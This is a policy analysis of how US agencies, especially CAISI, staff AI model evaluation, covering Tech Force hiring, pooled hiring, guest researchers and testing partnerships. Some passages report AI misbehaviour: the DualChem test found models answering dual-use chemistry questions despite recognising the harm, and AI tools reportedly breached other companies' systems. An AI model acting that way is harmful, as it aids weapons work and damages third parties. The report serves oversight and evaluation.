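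Three existing programs also recruited for the surge. Agencies made most of the early hires themselves, and not all of those were for fixed terms.

| Route | Who it takes, and for how long | AI hires by end of March 2024 | Planned, April to August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Digital Service (White House) | Senior technologists, temporarily | 1 | 7 |
| Presidential Innovation Fellows (GSA) | Senior advisers, one year | 21 | 13 |
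| US Digital Corps (GSA) | Early-career staff, two years and then a permanent job | 0 | 52 |
| Agencies' own hiring | Anyone, terms vary | More than 150 | No figure |

The two GSA programs received over 2,500 applications for AI-related roles in the two weeks after the order. The Digital Service expected to hire about eight of its 507 applicants with AI skills, or fewer than 2%. This fits rebuilding.tech's view that capable people will apply but the government fails to hire them, though a program can also reject applicants because they aren't good enough.

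The total passed 200 in July 2024 (White House, 2024) and 250 by November (OPM, 2024), well short of the plan for agencies to hire more than 500 further people by September 2025. The task force's count included "AI-enabling" staff such as lawyers, program managers and recruiters, as well as engineers.

Most of the work the government described involved using AI or setting rules for its use. Recruits advised on AI purchases, looked for ways to speed up permits and wrote policy for agencies. The Department of Homeland Security planned an AI Corps of 50 people to work on air travel, border security, child exploitation and cyber threats, and its first 15 members had started by July 2024 (Federal News Network's *White House says agencies hired 200 AI experts so far*). The Presidential Innovation Fellows took their first all-AI group, 11 people on one-year tours, in June 2024 (Government Executive's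 *GSA announces 11 new Presidential Innovation Fellows to focus on AI*, 2024).

Some recruits may have had few of the resources they needed. The task force surveyed 161 federal employees at 36 agencies, and about half lacked the data, software or computing power to build, test or audit AI. Someone on a one-year tour can spend much of it waiting for access.

### How many stayed

Several former officials told TIME that the new administration had pushed out most of the 250 recruits by April 2025. The Independent reports that Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency dismissed surge recruits when it took over the Digital Service, and that others lost their jobs when Musk closed a GSA technology office. It puts the dismissals at the Digital Service in the hundreds. That can't be right for surge recruits alone, because the task force expected only eight of them to be there by August 2024.

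The Digital Corps was a bigger loss than the senior advisers on one-year tours, who were going to leave anyway. The Corps trained young technologists for permanent jobs, and it has not taken a new class since President Trump returned to office.

### What the Tech Force offers

OPM launched the Tech Force on December 15, 2025. It planned to recruit 1,000 people a year, most of them early in their careers, to serve for up to two years. As LawAI's *US Tech Force* explains, OPM finds and tests the candidates, while agencies hire them under Schedule A, pay for them and choose their projects.

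Tech Force salaries run from $150,000 to $200,000, mostly at grades GS-13 and GS-14, according to Fortune (2025). The Digital Corps started people in Washington at GS-9, with a salary of $86,000. OPM needed no new pay law to offer the higher salaries because it put beginners in a high grade.

The lowest Tech Force salary is more than NIST plans to pay one of CAISI's two new senior cyber offense specialists. Yet OPM's own first Tech Force recruit had graduated from college the year before. In Nextgov/FCW's *Tech Force set out to hire 1,000 technologists last year* (2026), a person familiar with the program said that applicants lacked the usual experience of a GS-14, and wondered how their pay would affect colleagues' morale. NIST could grade its own technical posts higher, though this would help least with senior people, whose pay is already close to the legal ceiling.

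Partner companies provide training and mentors, lend experienced managers and promise to consider former recruits for jobs. OPM named 29 partners at the launch and had about 40 by May. The original list included OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, but not Anthropic. Scott Kupor, OPM's director, plans a job fair for people finishing their two years, MeriTalk reports. The companies have not committed to hiring anyone, according to TechInformed.

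### Half the target after eleven months

In December 2025 Kupor thought the first 1,000 might be in place by the end of March. OPM then extended the application deadline from January 16 to February 2, citing "tremendous interest", GovCIO Media & Research reported. Candidates took an outside company's technical test, and those who did well went on to a résumé review and a technical interview. OPM compiled lists of those who passed for agencies to choose from.

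| 2026 | Candidates on OPM's lists | Selected by agencies | At work |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Just over 700 | Some offers made | Kupor unsure if anyone had started |
| May | No figure | 180 to 200 | 10 |
| June | 911 | No figure | About 60 |
| November 17 | No figure | No figure | About 500 |

The April row comes from FedScoop's *OPM is floating hundreds of Tech Force candidates to agencies* and the May row from Nextgov/FCW. The total of 911 candidates is the sum of three lists in Kupor's June memo to agencies, *Current OPM Cross-Government Hiring Actions* (2026). The other figures for people at work come from FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026).

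The target is now 1,000 by the end of 2026. About 20 people started each week between June and mid-November, and OPM would need about 80 a week to have 1,000 at work by New Year. It could reach the target sooner by counting people agencies have selected as well as those who have started. The Treasury's technology chief said in April that he had "already recruited over 100 people", in the same week that Kupor could not say whether anyone had started.

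Much of the delay came after OPM had finished its part. The Energy Department's chief information officer, Dawn Zimmer, complained in June that agencies took a long time to bring in people they had already chosen. Kupor said personnel offices were confused about which hiring rules applied. Pete Waterman, who runs GSA's security approval program for cloud services, wrote on LinkedIn in August that veterans' preference had made Tech Force hiring difficult. GSA temporarily put him on leave because of the post.

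Even so, 500 people in eleven months is twice as many as joined through the surge in a year, and far more than the 21 DHS hired in the first year of its special pay system. But they replace only one in forty of the almost 20,000 technology workers who left the government in 2025.

### Software and network defense, not model testing

In December 2026, OPM began looking for security engineers who can use AI to protect federal systems (Curi, 2026, *The Trump administration is recruiting AI engineers to defend federal systems*). The engineers will search these systems for weaknesses and build new defenses. OPM had already opened a more general security role in April, at agencies' request, to protect "federal systems and infrastructure". It has also set up separate tracks for NASA and the Pentagon. The Pentagon's track, War Force, is for software engineers.

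OPM has not reported any Tech Force recruits who test frontier models or write AI security standards. Its June lists had 431 software engineers, 271 project managers and 209 data analysts, with no separate list for AI evaluation. LawAI noticed the same gap in the program's list of projects, which covers deploying AI, building applications, modernizing data and delivering online services. A few recruits may do some testing within those jobs, but the published categories would not show it.

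The surge probably did somewhat better. The task force told Biden that its recruits would help make sure powerful models were safe, and the US AI Safety Institute was hiring that year. But the task force grouped its recruits by hiring route rather than by the work they did, so the number who went to the institute is unknown.

CAISI could still use the Tech Force, since its parent department, Commerce, is a participating agency. Software engineers could build the mock networks and tools that a hacking evaluation needs, leaving CAISI's specialists to design the tests. The security engineers, like CISA's researchers, are a closer match for CAISI's work.

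The obstacle is money, because OPM doesn't pay the recruits. Under IFP's cost model, a recruit on $150,000 would cost CAISI about $350,000 a year with overhead, contracts and computing. Five would take the money for almost four of its 22 ordinary posts. LawAI wants Congress to fund such recruits separately. It also thinks adding evaluation work to the program would attract strong candidates, because that work is hard to find outside government.

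### Choosing from a shared list

The Tech Force uses pooled hiring, in which one agency advertises a job and tests the applicants, and several agencies then hire from the same list. A 2016 law lets agencies share these lists. Applicants apply only once, and a small agency gets candidates it could not have afforded to find and test.

Pooled hiring has worked when the White House pushed it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Successful Pooled Hiring Starts With Diving the Deep End* was written by a former White House budget official who helped promote the method under Biden. In that period, OPM and seven agencies hired about 5,000 people for infrastructure programs, and the Agriculture Department filled 39 personnel jobs from one candidate list. Other lists led to few hires, and candidates dropped off them before getting an offer.

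Agencies asked for candidates, then lost the budget to hire them or no longer needed them. Many hiring managers didn't know a list existed, and the hiring software didn't show it. OPM also requires an agency using another agency's list to check that the original test suits the job it is filling, and some agencies screened everybody again. A list for permanent jobs in Washington may not cover a temporary job or one in another city.

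The Presidential Management Fellows program, which placed graduates in agencies until 2025, had similar trouble. LawAI reports that, on average, half of its finalists over its last ten years never got a federal job. Agencies had to pay OPM $8,000 for each finalist they hired, and slow offers probably drove others away. The Tech Force has 500 people at work, equal to 55% of the 911 candidates on the June lists. The true share of candidates at work is probably lower because OPM kept adding candidates.

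FAS proposes that agencies commit to funded posts before OPM advertises, then interview on the same days and make offers within 48 hours. In the Tech Force, agencies share only the recruiting and testing. Each agency still interviews and makes offers at its own pace, and most of this year's delay occurred at those stages.

Pooled hiring suits jobs that agencies fill in large numbers. CAISI may want one person who can attack a model's safeguards and another who understands pathogens, and few agencies need either. A shared list of offensive security researchers is more promising, because CISA, the NSA and the Pentagon want them too. CAISI would have to compete with all three for the best candidates, so it would need to interview quickly.

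### Managers with company shares

The Tech Force brings in managers from partner companies to make up for its lack of experience. They take unpaid leave, become federal employees and lead teams of younger recruits. Only three or four managers were in the process of joining in May.

This differs from an ordinary talent exchange, in which a company lends someone to an agency and usually keeps paying them. The Partnership for Public Service's *The Benefits, Challenges and Potential of Federal Public-Private Talent Exchanges* (2021) found that Congress had allowed such exchanges at only a few agencies. Homeland Security used its program to borrow a Disney executive to improve queues at airport passport control. With OPM's permission, any agency can also use a Schedule A provision for industry exchanges, but the Partnership could not find one that had.

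Exchange agreements normally bar company employees from inherently governmental work. Tech Force managers don't face that limit because they are government employees, but they still have a stake in their old companies. Kupor said they would not have to sell their shares, and in March the Justice Department approved a plan for them to keep deferred pay, such as stock that vests later. This removes one of the largest costs of joining the government for an experienced engineer, but it also worries ethics experts.

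The usual recusal rules still apply. A manager from OpenAI could rebuild a veterans' benefits website with little difficulty but could not test OpenAI's models at CAISI. It is still better for evaluators to sell their shares, even though CAISI loses some candidates as a result. Company managers could still train CAISI's staff in general engineering, where a conflict is much less likely.

### What two years can achieve

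The best argument for a short tour is that an engineer who would never choose a government career may accept two years. AISI has recruited well with a two-year minimum, but its engineers can stay longer if they like the job. Tech Force recruits may apply for other federal posts, although OPM doesn't particularly expect them to stay.

Supporters also say that short tours bring in up-to-date skills. This is true of engineers who come straight from an AI company, but less true of recent graduates, who may have used the newest models without having trained or attacked one. The promised path back to industry also means something different for graduates, because most have no job there to return to. They are starting a career and get a good salary, training and some contacts, which may be why so many applied.

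Beginners spend more of a tour learning the job. A borrowed researcher might give CAISI 18 useful months out of 24. A graduate who takes six months instead of three to learn to run evaluations unaided would give it 15, and for part of that time an experienced evaluator would have to teach instead of testing. A team of 22 can take on one or two such recruits at a time. OPM's July guidance, as summarized by MeriTalk, asks agencies to make at least 33% of their outside hires early-career. That is reasonable for a large department, but CAISI would do better with a lower share.

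The Tech Force has no retention figures yet, because nobody on a full two-year tour will finish before spring 2028. Those who joined in the second half of 2026 will leave within about six months of each other, taking what they know about the systems they built. Their tours should end before the next president takes office in January 2029, but anyone who joins for two years after January 2027 will still be in the job then, as the surge's recruits were when the president changed in 2025.

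LawAI suggests that the president could keep more of these recruits at little cost by granting "non-competitive eligibility" to those who complete their tours. Agencies could then hire them without another open competition, as they already can with former Peace Corps volunteers. If the eligibility lasted three years, an engineer could finish a tour, work at an AI company and then join CAISI with the experience it lacks.

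## Partnerships that replace hiring

CAISI would have to pay for any Tech Force recruits it took on, but it can also get work done by people who stay on someone else's payroll. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, a call for experts published in December 2025, offered federal jobs, guest researcher arrangements and collaborations with nonprofits. CAISI was looking for software engineers, AI researchers, cyber and biosecurity experts, and people who know how to check whether a test measures what it should. Anyone interested could fill in a short form. CAISI has offices in Washington and downtown San Francisco, so people at San Francisco's AI companies could join without moving.

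### Guest researchers

A guest researcher works alongside NIST's staff without becoming an employee. The program for Americans is open to any citizen with the right technical skills, according to NIST's *Guest Researchers* (2009). The researcher proposes a project to one of NIST's divisions. The division then needs approval from the head of its laboratory, writes a work plan, and decides whether the guest needs a security investigation. NIST had 3,883 guest researchers in fiscal 2019, according to Child's *Providing NIST Guest Researchers with the Tools they Need*. That is more than the roughly 3,400 employees it had in early 2025.

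NIST normally pays guests nothing. NIST's *Domestic Associate Agreement* (2015) requires them to give up any claim to pay unless they already work for the federal government or have federal funding, such as a grant or fellowship. A university, nonprofit or private funder usually has to support them. However, the agency can reimburse a researcher's salary under an IPA assignment.

The program does have two advantages over IPA assignments. NIST opens it to people from any kind of employer, and a separate program takes foreign researchers if another organization sponsors them, so CAISI could work with some of the many specialists who can't take a federal job because they aren't citizens.

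However, the standard agreement keeps guests out of much of CAISI's most important work. Unless NIST approves an exception, they can't work on projects that may involve another organization's trade secrets, and an AI company's unreleased model contains many. Guests' results also aren't confidential. A guest could improve the statistics behind an evaluation or test a Chinese model that anyone can download, but would need an exception to test an unreleased OpenAI model.

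Guests must also follow NIST's publication policies. If the 2026 pause on CAISI's public reports covers guests, one could work there for a year without a NIST salary and have nothing to publish.

### Agreements with organizations

NIST's March 2026 briefing for its advisory committee lists the agreements CAISI has with other organizations:

| Type of agreement | What CAISI gets | Partners |
|---|---|---|
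| Memorandum of understanding | Access to models before and after release, confidential exchange of results, permission to attack safeguards | AI companies, AISI, GSA |
| Cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) or data transfer agreement | Private tests, company data on how AI is spreading, the right to share tests that CAISI has improved | METR, Scale AI, RAND, SecureBio, Carnegie Mellon and others, plus over 290 organizations in a consortium |

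Permission to attack safeguards matters because AI companies' terms of service normally forbid such attacks. Not every partner provides everything listed in its row. Under the GSA memorandum, for instance, CAISI supplies expertise rather than receiving it.

Under a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), a federal laboratory and an outside partner do research together. The laboratory can contribute staff, equipment and data, but the law bars it from contributing money. That suits CAISI, which has a $10 million budget, but it also means the center can only get work from partners who have their own reasons to do it.

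### Scale AI's chemistry test

Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and builds tests for AI models, signed a CRADA with the center in February 2025. Scale published the first result, a chemistry test called DualChem, on October 28, 2026. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes the test and how the partners divided the work.

DualChem has 600 questions on subjects such as designing and making molecules. The questions are ambiguous because the same process could produce something useful or something dangerous, whereas older tests mostly asked models for openly harmful help. Scale had experts compile the questions and PhD-level reviewers check them, then ran the test on about 30 frontier models. The models typically got about half the answers right, and the best got about 67%.

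More worryingly, the models often recognized that a question could have a harmful use and answered it anyway. Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, expected them to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

The government chose chemistry as the subject and contributed its knowledge of the risks, while Scale built and ran the test. Neither side has said what it cost. A CRADA can't carry federal money to a partner, so Scale presumably paid for its own work unless it had a separate contract. It had a commercial reason to, since it hopes to build similar tests for the government in other fields. Max Fenkell, its head of policy, told FedScoop that Scale could "easily go build this over and over again". The first test appeared 20 months after the agreement, though some of that time may have been spent deciding what to test.

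CAISI still needs its own chemists to use the results. A score of 67% doesn't show whether a model could help a beginner make a weapon. The model might fail on the one step where most beginners fail, or it might get that step right and fail on material found in any textbook. Judging this may require classified knowledge of where real weapons programs got stuck. Fenkell agrees that the government has to analyze the results and make the policy decisions.

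CAISI also has to be able to check Scale's work, because Scale isn't fully independent of the industry. Meta, which builds its own frontier models, bought 49% of the company in June 2025. CAISI should be able to rerun part of the test itself on models from Meta and its competitors, though the investment doesn't mean Scale favored Meta's models.

The partnership helped in 2026 because Scale could publish its findings while reports by CAISI's own staff were on hold.

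### Testing a model without seeing it

Scale keeps DualChem's questions private because a model can learn the answers to a test that circulates widely. But testing a model on a company's servers usually means showing the company the questions, and the company doesn't want to give the tester a copy of its model.

In March 2026 CAISI signed a CRADA with OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops software for this problem. *NIST’s CAISI Collaborates With OpenMined to Develop Privacy-Preserving Methods for AI Evaluations* (Collins, 2026) explains that OpenMined's main program, PySyft, lets researchers analyze private data without seeing or copying it. For an AI evaluation, the idea is to run the test where neither side can inspect the other's material, and to release only the results that both have agreed to share. One way is to use a secure enclave, a sealed area of a computer whose contents even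 the machine's owner can't read. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes OpenMined's earlier work with Anthropic and AISI on this approach.

OpenMined provides the software, and its staff and CAISI's do the research together. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) mentions no payment, so OpenMined probably relies on its own donors and grants. CAISI has not yet published any evaluations from the agreement. The first may not concern weapons or hacking, because NIST's example of a use for the methods is measuring AI's effect on workers' productivity.

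The software can enforce a bad agreement as well as a good one, so CAISI would still need evaluators who know how to design each test and which results to ask for. A final score is rarely enough because, as IFP points out, evaluators have to read through hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to find out whether it solved a problem by brute force or failed because the question was flawed. If a company agreed to release only the score, CAISI could conclude that a model is safe when the test was broken.

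### What the AI companies contribute

CAISI's May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI cover tests before release, assessments afterwards and joint security research, according to Digital Watch's *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI*. The developer provides the model, and staff from CAISI and other agencies test it. In *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* (2026), Microsoft also promised technical expertise and experience of running AI systems.

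Fall, then CAISI's director, said these agreements "help us scale our work", ExecutiveGov reported. The research that companies share with CAISI does help it scale, but each agreement also brings more models to test, so CAISI needs more evaluators.

The agreements also depend on the companies' consent, and a company could still refuse to let CAISI test its next model. The White House settled the details of separate voluntary hacking tests in August 2026, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). In September, AI executives signed a safety accord with President Trump. Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills the same month (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

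### Paying researchers to work elsewhere

The AI Security Institute (AISI) also funds outside research. Its Alignment Project supports work on making AI systems reliably do what people intend. By June 2026, the project had awarded over £27 million to more than 60 teams around the world, according to AISI's advert for a chief research officer.

The average award is about £450,000. A Level 5 researcher at AISI costs about £128,000 a year in salary and pension contributions, so the average award would fund one for three and a half years. The whole £27 million would fund about 210 years of such work, twice what AISI's entire technical staff does in a year. AISI shared this cost with the project's other backers, which include governments, charities and companies such as Anthropic and Amazon Web Services.

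Grants suit this kind of research because it can take years and much of it doesn't require secret information. A mathematician in Toronto or Berlin can work on it without a clearance, a civil service contract or a move to London. But a grant holder can't easily replace an evaluator who has to test a model in the week before its launch. AISI also needed experts to choose between proposals, and it had them because it had already hired well-known researchers.

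CAISI can't afford anything like the Alignment Project. IFP's cost model allows about $38,500 per employee for contracts and grants, or around $850,000 for a staff of 22. At $1.30 to the pound, that would pay for one average Alignment Project award and leave about $265,000.

### Private money through a NIST foundation

Some members of Congress want private donors to support NIST's work. The Expanding Partnerships for Innovation and Competitiveness (EPIC) Act would create a nonprofit Foundation for Standards and Metrology (metrology is the science of measurement). The foundation could raise money from companies, charities and individuals, and spend it on research, facilities and people. Similar foundations already support the National Institutes of Health and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

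The foundation could pay NIST's guest researchers directly. The U.S. Congress's *Expanding Partnerships for Innovation and Competitiveness Act* (2025) lists fellowships, stipends, health insurance and housing among the support the foundation could offer. A security researcher could then spend a year at CAISI without finding a university to pay for it. The restriction on trade secrets would remain, so CAISI would still need exceptions for these fellows to work on unreleased models.

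The bill has several safeguards against donors buying influence:

- The board has eleven unpaid voting members from different sectors, and none of them can work for the Commerce Department. NIST's director sits on the board without a vote.
- The board has to write rules on conflicts of interest and set "appropriate limits" on donors' power to decide how the foundation uses their money or who receives it.
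- The foundation has to publish a yearly report that names its donors and any conditions on their gifts.
- Nobody at the foundation, including its fellows, can exercise administrative control over a federal employee.

These disclosure rules are stronger than those for IPA assignments, where an intermediary can hide the original donor. But the bill lets the board decide what limits are appropriate, and the sections on donations don't exclude the companies whose models CAISI tests. OpenAI, for example, could give money for evaluation fellowships in general. Even if it had no say in choosing the fellows, a fellow who wanted a second year would know that OpenAI was funding the fellowships.

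The foundation would also take time to help. It would get only $500,000 to $1.25 million a year from NIST's appropriations, according to LegiPlex, and would have to produce a plan to support itself within five years. In a statement collected by the House Science Committee Democrats, the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, welcomed the foundation as a supplement to what Congress provides.

The bill's sponsors include Senators Chris Coons, a Democrat, and Todd Young, a Republican. An earlier version failed to pass in the previous Congress. As of May 2026, AIP's *Expanding Partnerships for Innovation and Competitiveness (EPIC) Act of 2025* listed no action on the House version since its introduction in April 2025. If the bill doesn't pass before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

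### Evaluators inside the companies

AI companies have recently begun to let outside evaluators work inside them. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six people from METR access similar to an employee's (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). METR is a nonprofit that began as a team at the Alignment Research Center. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other outside evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

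OpenAI followed in November with four organizations, named in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) as METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

These evaluators may learn things that a government tester with access only to a finished model would miss, such as how a company uses its models before release. But both companies can keep some of the most sensitive evidence out of the published reports.

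Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners who work inside large banks, but those examiners work for the government, and a bank can't choose or dismiss them. Anthropic chose METR and set the terms of its access. Bank examiners' reports are usually confidential, so METR's work is more useful to the public in that respect. An official who needs the evidence behind a redacted paragraph would get less from it, though a government evaluator sworn to secrecy could perhaps read that evidence if Anthropic agreed.

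### Can outside evaluators keep the government's staff small?

Scale AI argued in February 2025 that without outside testers, governments would have to build their own testing operations, which would be slow and expensive. Scale's *AI Is Moving at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) develops this idea into a plan in which outside evaluators would build and run the tests, government agencies would choose the risks and interpret the results, and developers would provide their models. Scale thinks this could start immediately, without a new law or agency.

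Much of Scale's argument is sound, though it sells this kind of testing and so would benefit. An outside evaluator can pay market salaries, hire foreigners and make an offer within days. CAISI's 22 people can't build good tests for every danger, and its budget won't allow it to hire many more.

But a government without its own experts would struggle to tell a good test from a bad one, and would have to judge evaluators by reputation or price. IFP recommends that CAISI run and review even the general ability tests that companies already do well, so that officials have an independent check. It also says the briefings policymakers get now are infrequent and "sanitized" because government has too few experts to produce better ones.

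Another problem is that, under the arrangement Scale announced in 2025, a developer could have its model tested and then choose whether to share the results with the government. A company with an alarming result would have the most reason to keep it private. Officials could fix this by commissioning the tests themselves, as Scale's 2026 proposal suggests, but they would need people who can write the test specifications.

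Outside evaluators also come from the same small pool of experts. METR is a partner of CAISI and works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. If METR's methods failed to detect a danger, CAISI, Anthropic and OpenAI could all miss it. An in-house team using different methods would have a better chance of noticing it.

Outsiders can't compel a company to cooperate, but neither can CAISI or AISI, however many people they hire. The EU's AI Office can, with fewer than 40 people in its safety unit. Legislators have to grant that power, and they could also let a government send outside evaluators into a company on its behalf.

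Secrecy is a good reason to keep some work from guest researchers and a consortium of 290 organizations. It is a weaker reason not to use contractors, because many already have security clearances, including the people who design nuclear weapons at the Energy Department's laboratories. But a small nonprofit may have no cleared staff or secure rooms, and its employees would face the same wait for clearance as CISA's recruits.

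So partnerships can replace many more of the people who build and run tests than of those who specify and check them. Suppose CAISI relied on outside partners for hacking, chemistry and biology tests, but kept two specialists in each field to decide what to test and to review the results. That would take six of its 22 posts. One specialist in each field would take only three, but a single resignation could then leave CAISI unable to judge a test like DualChem.
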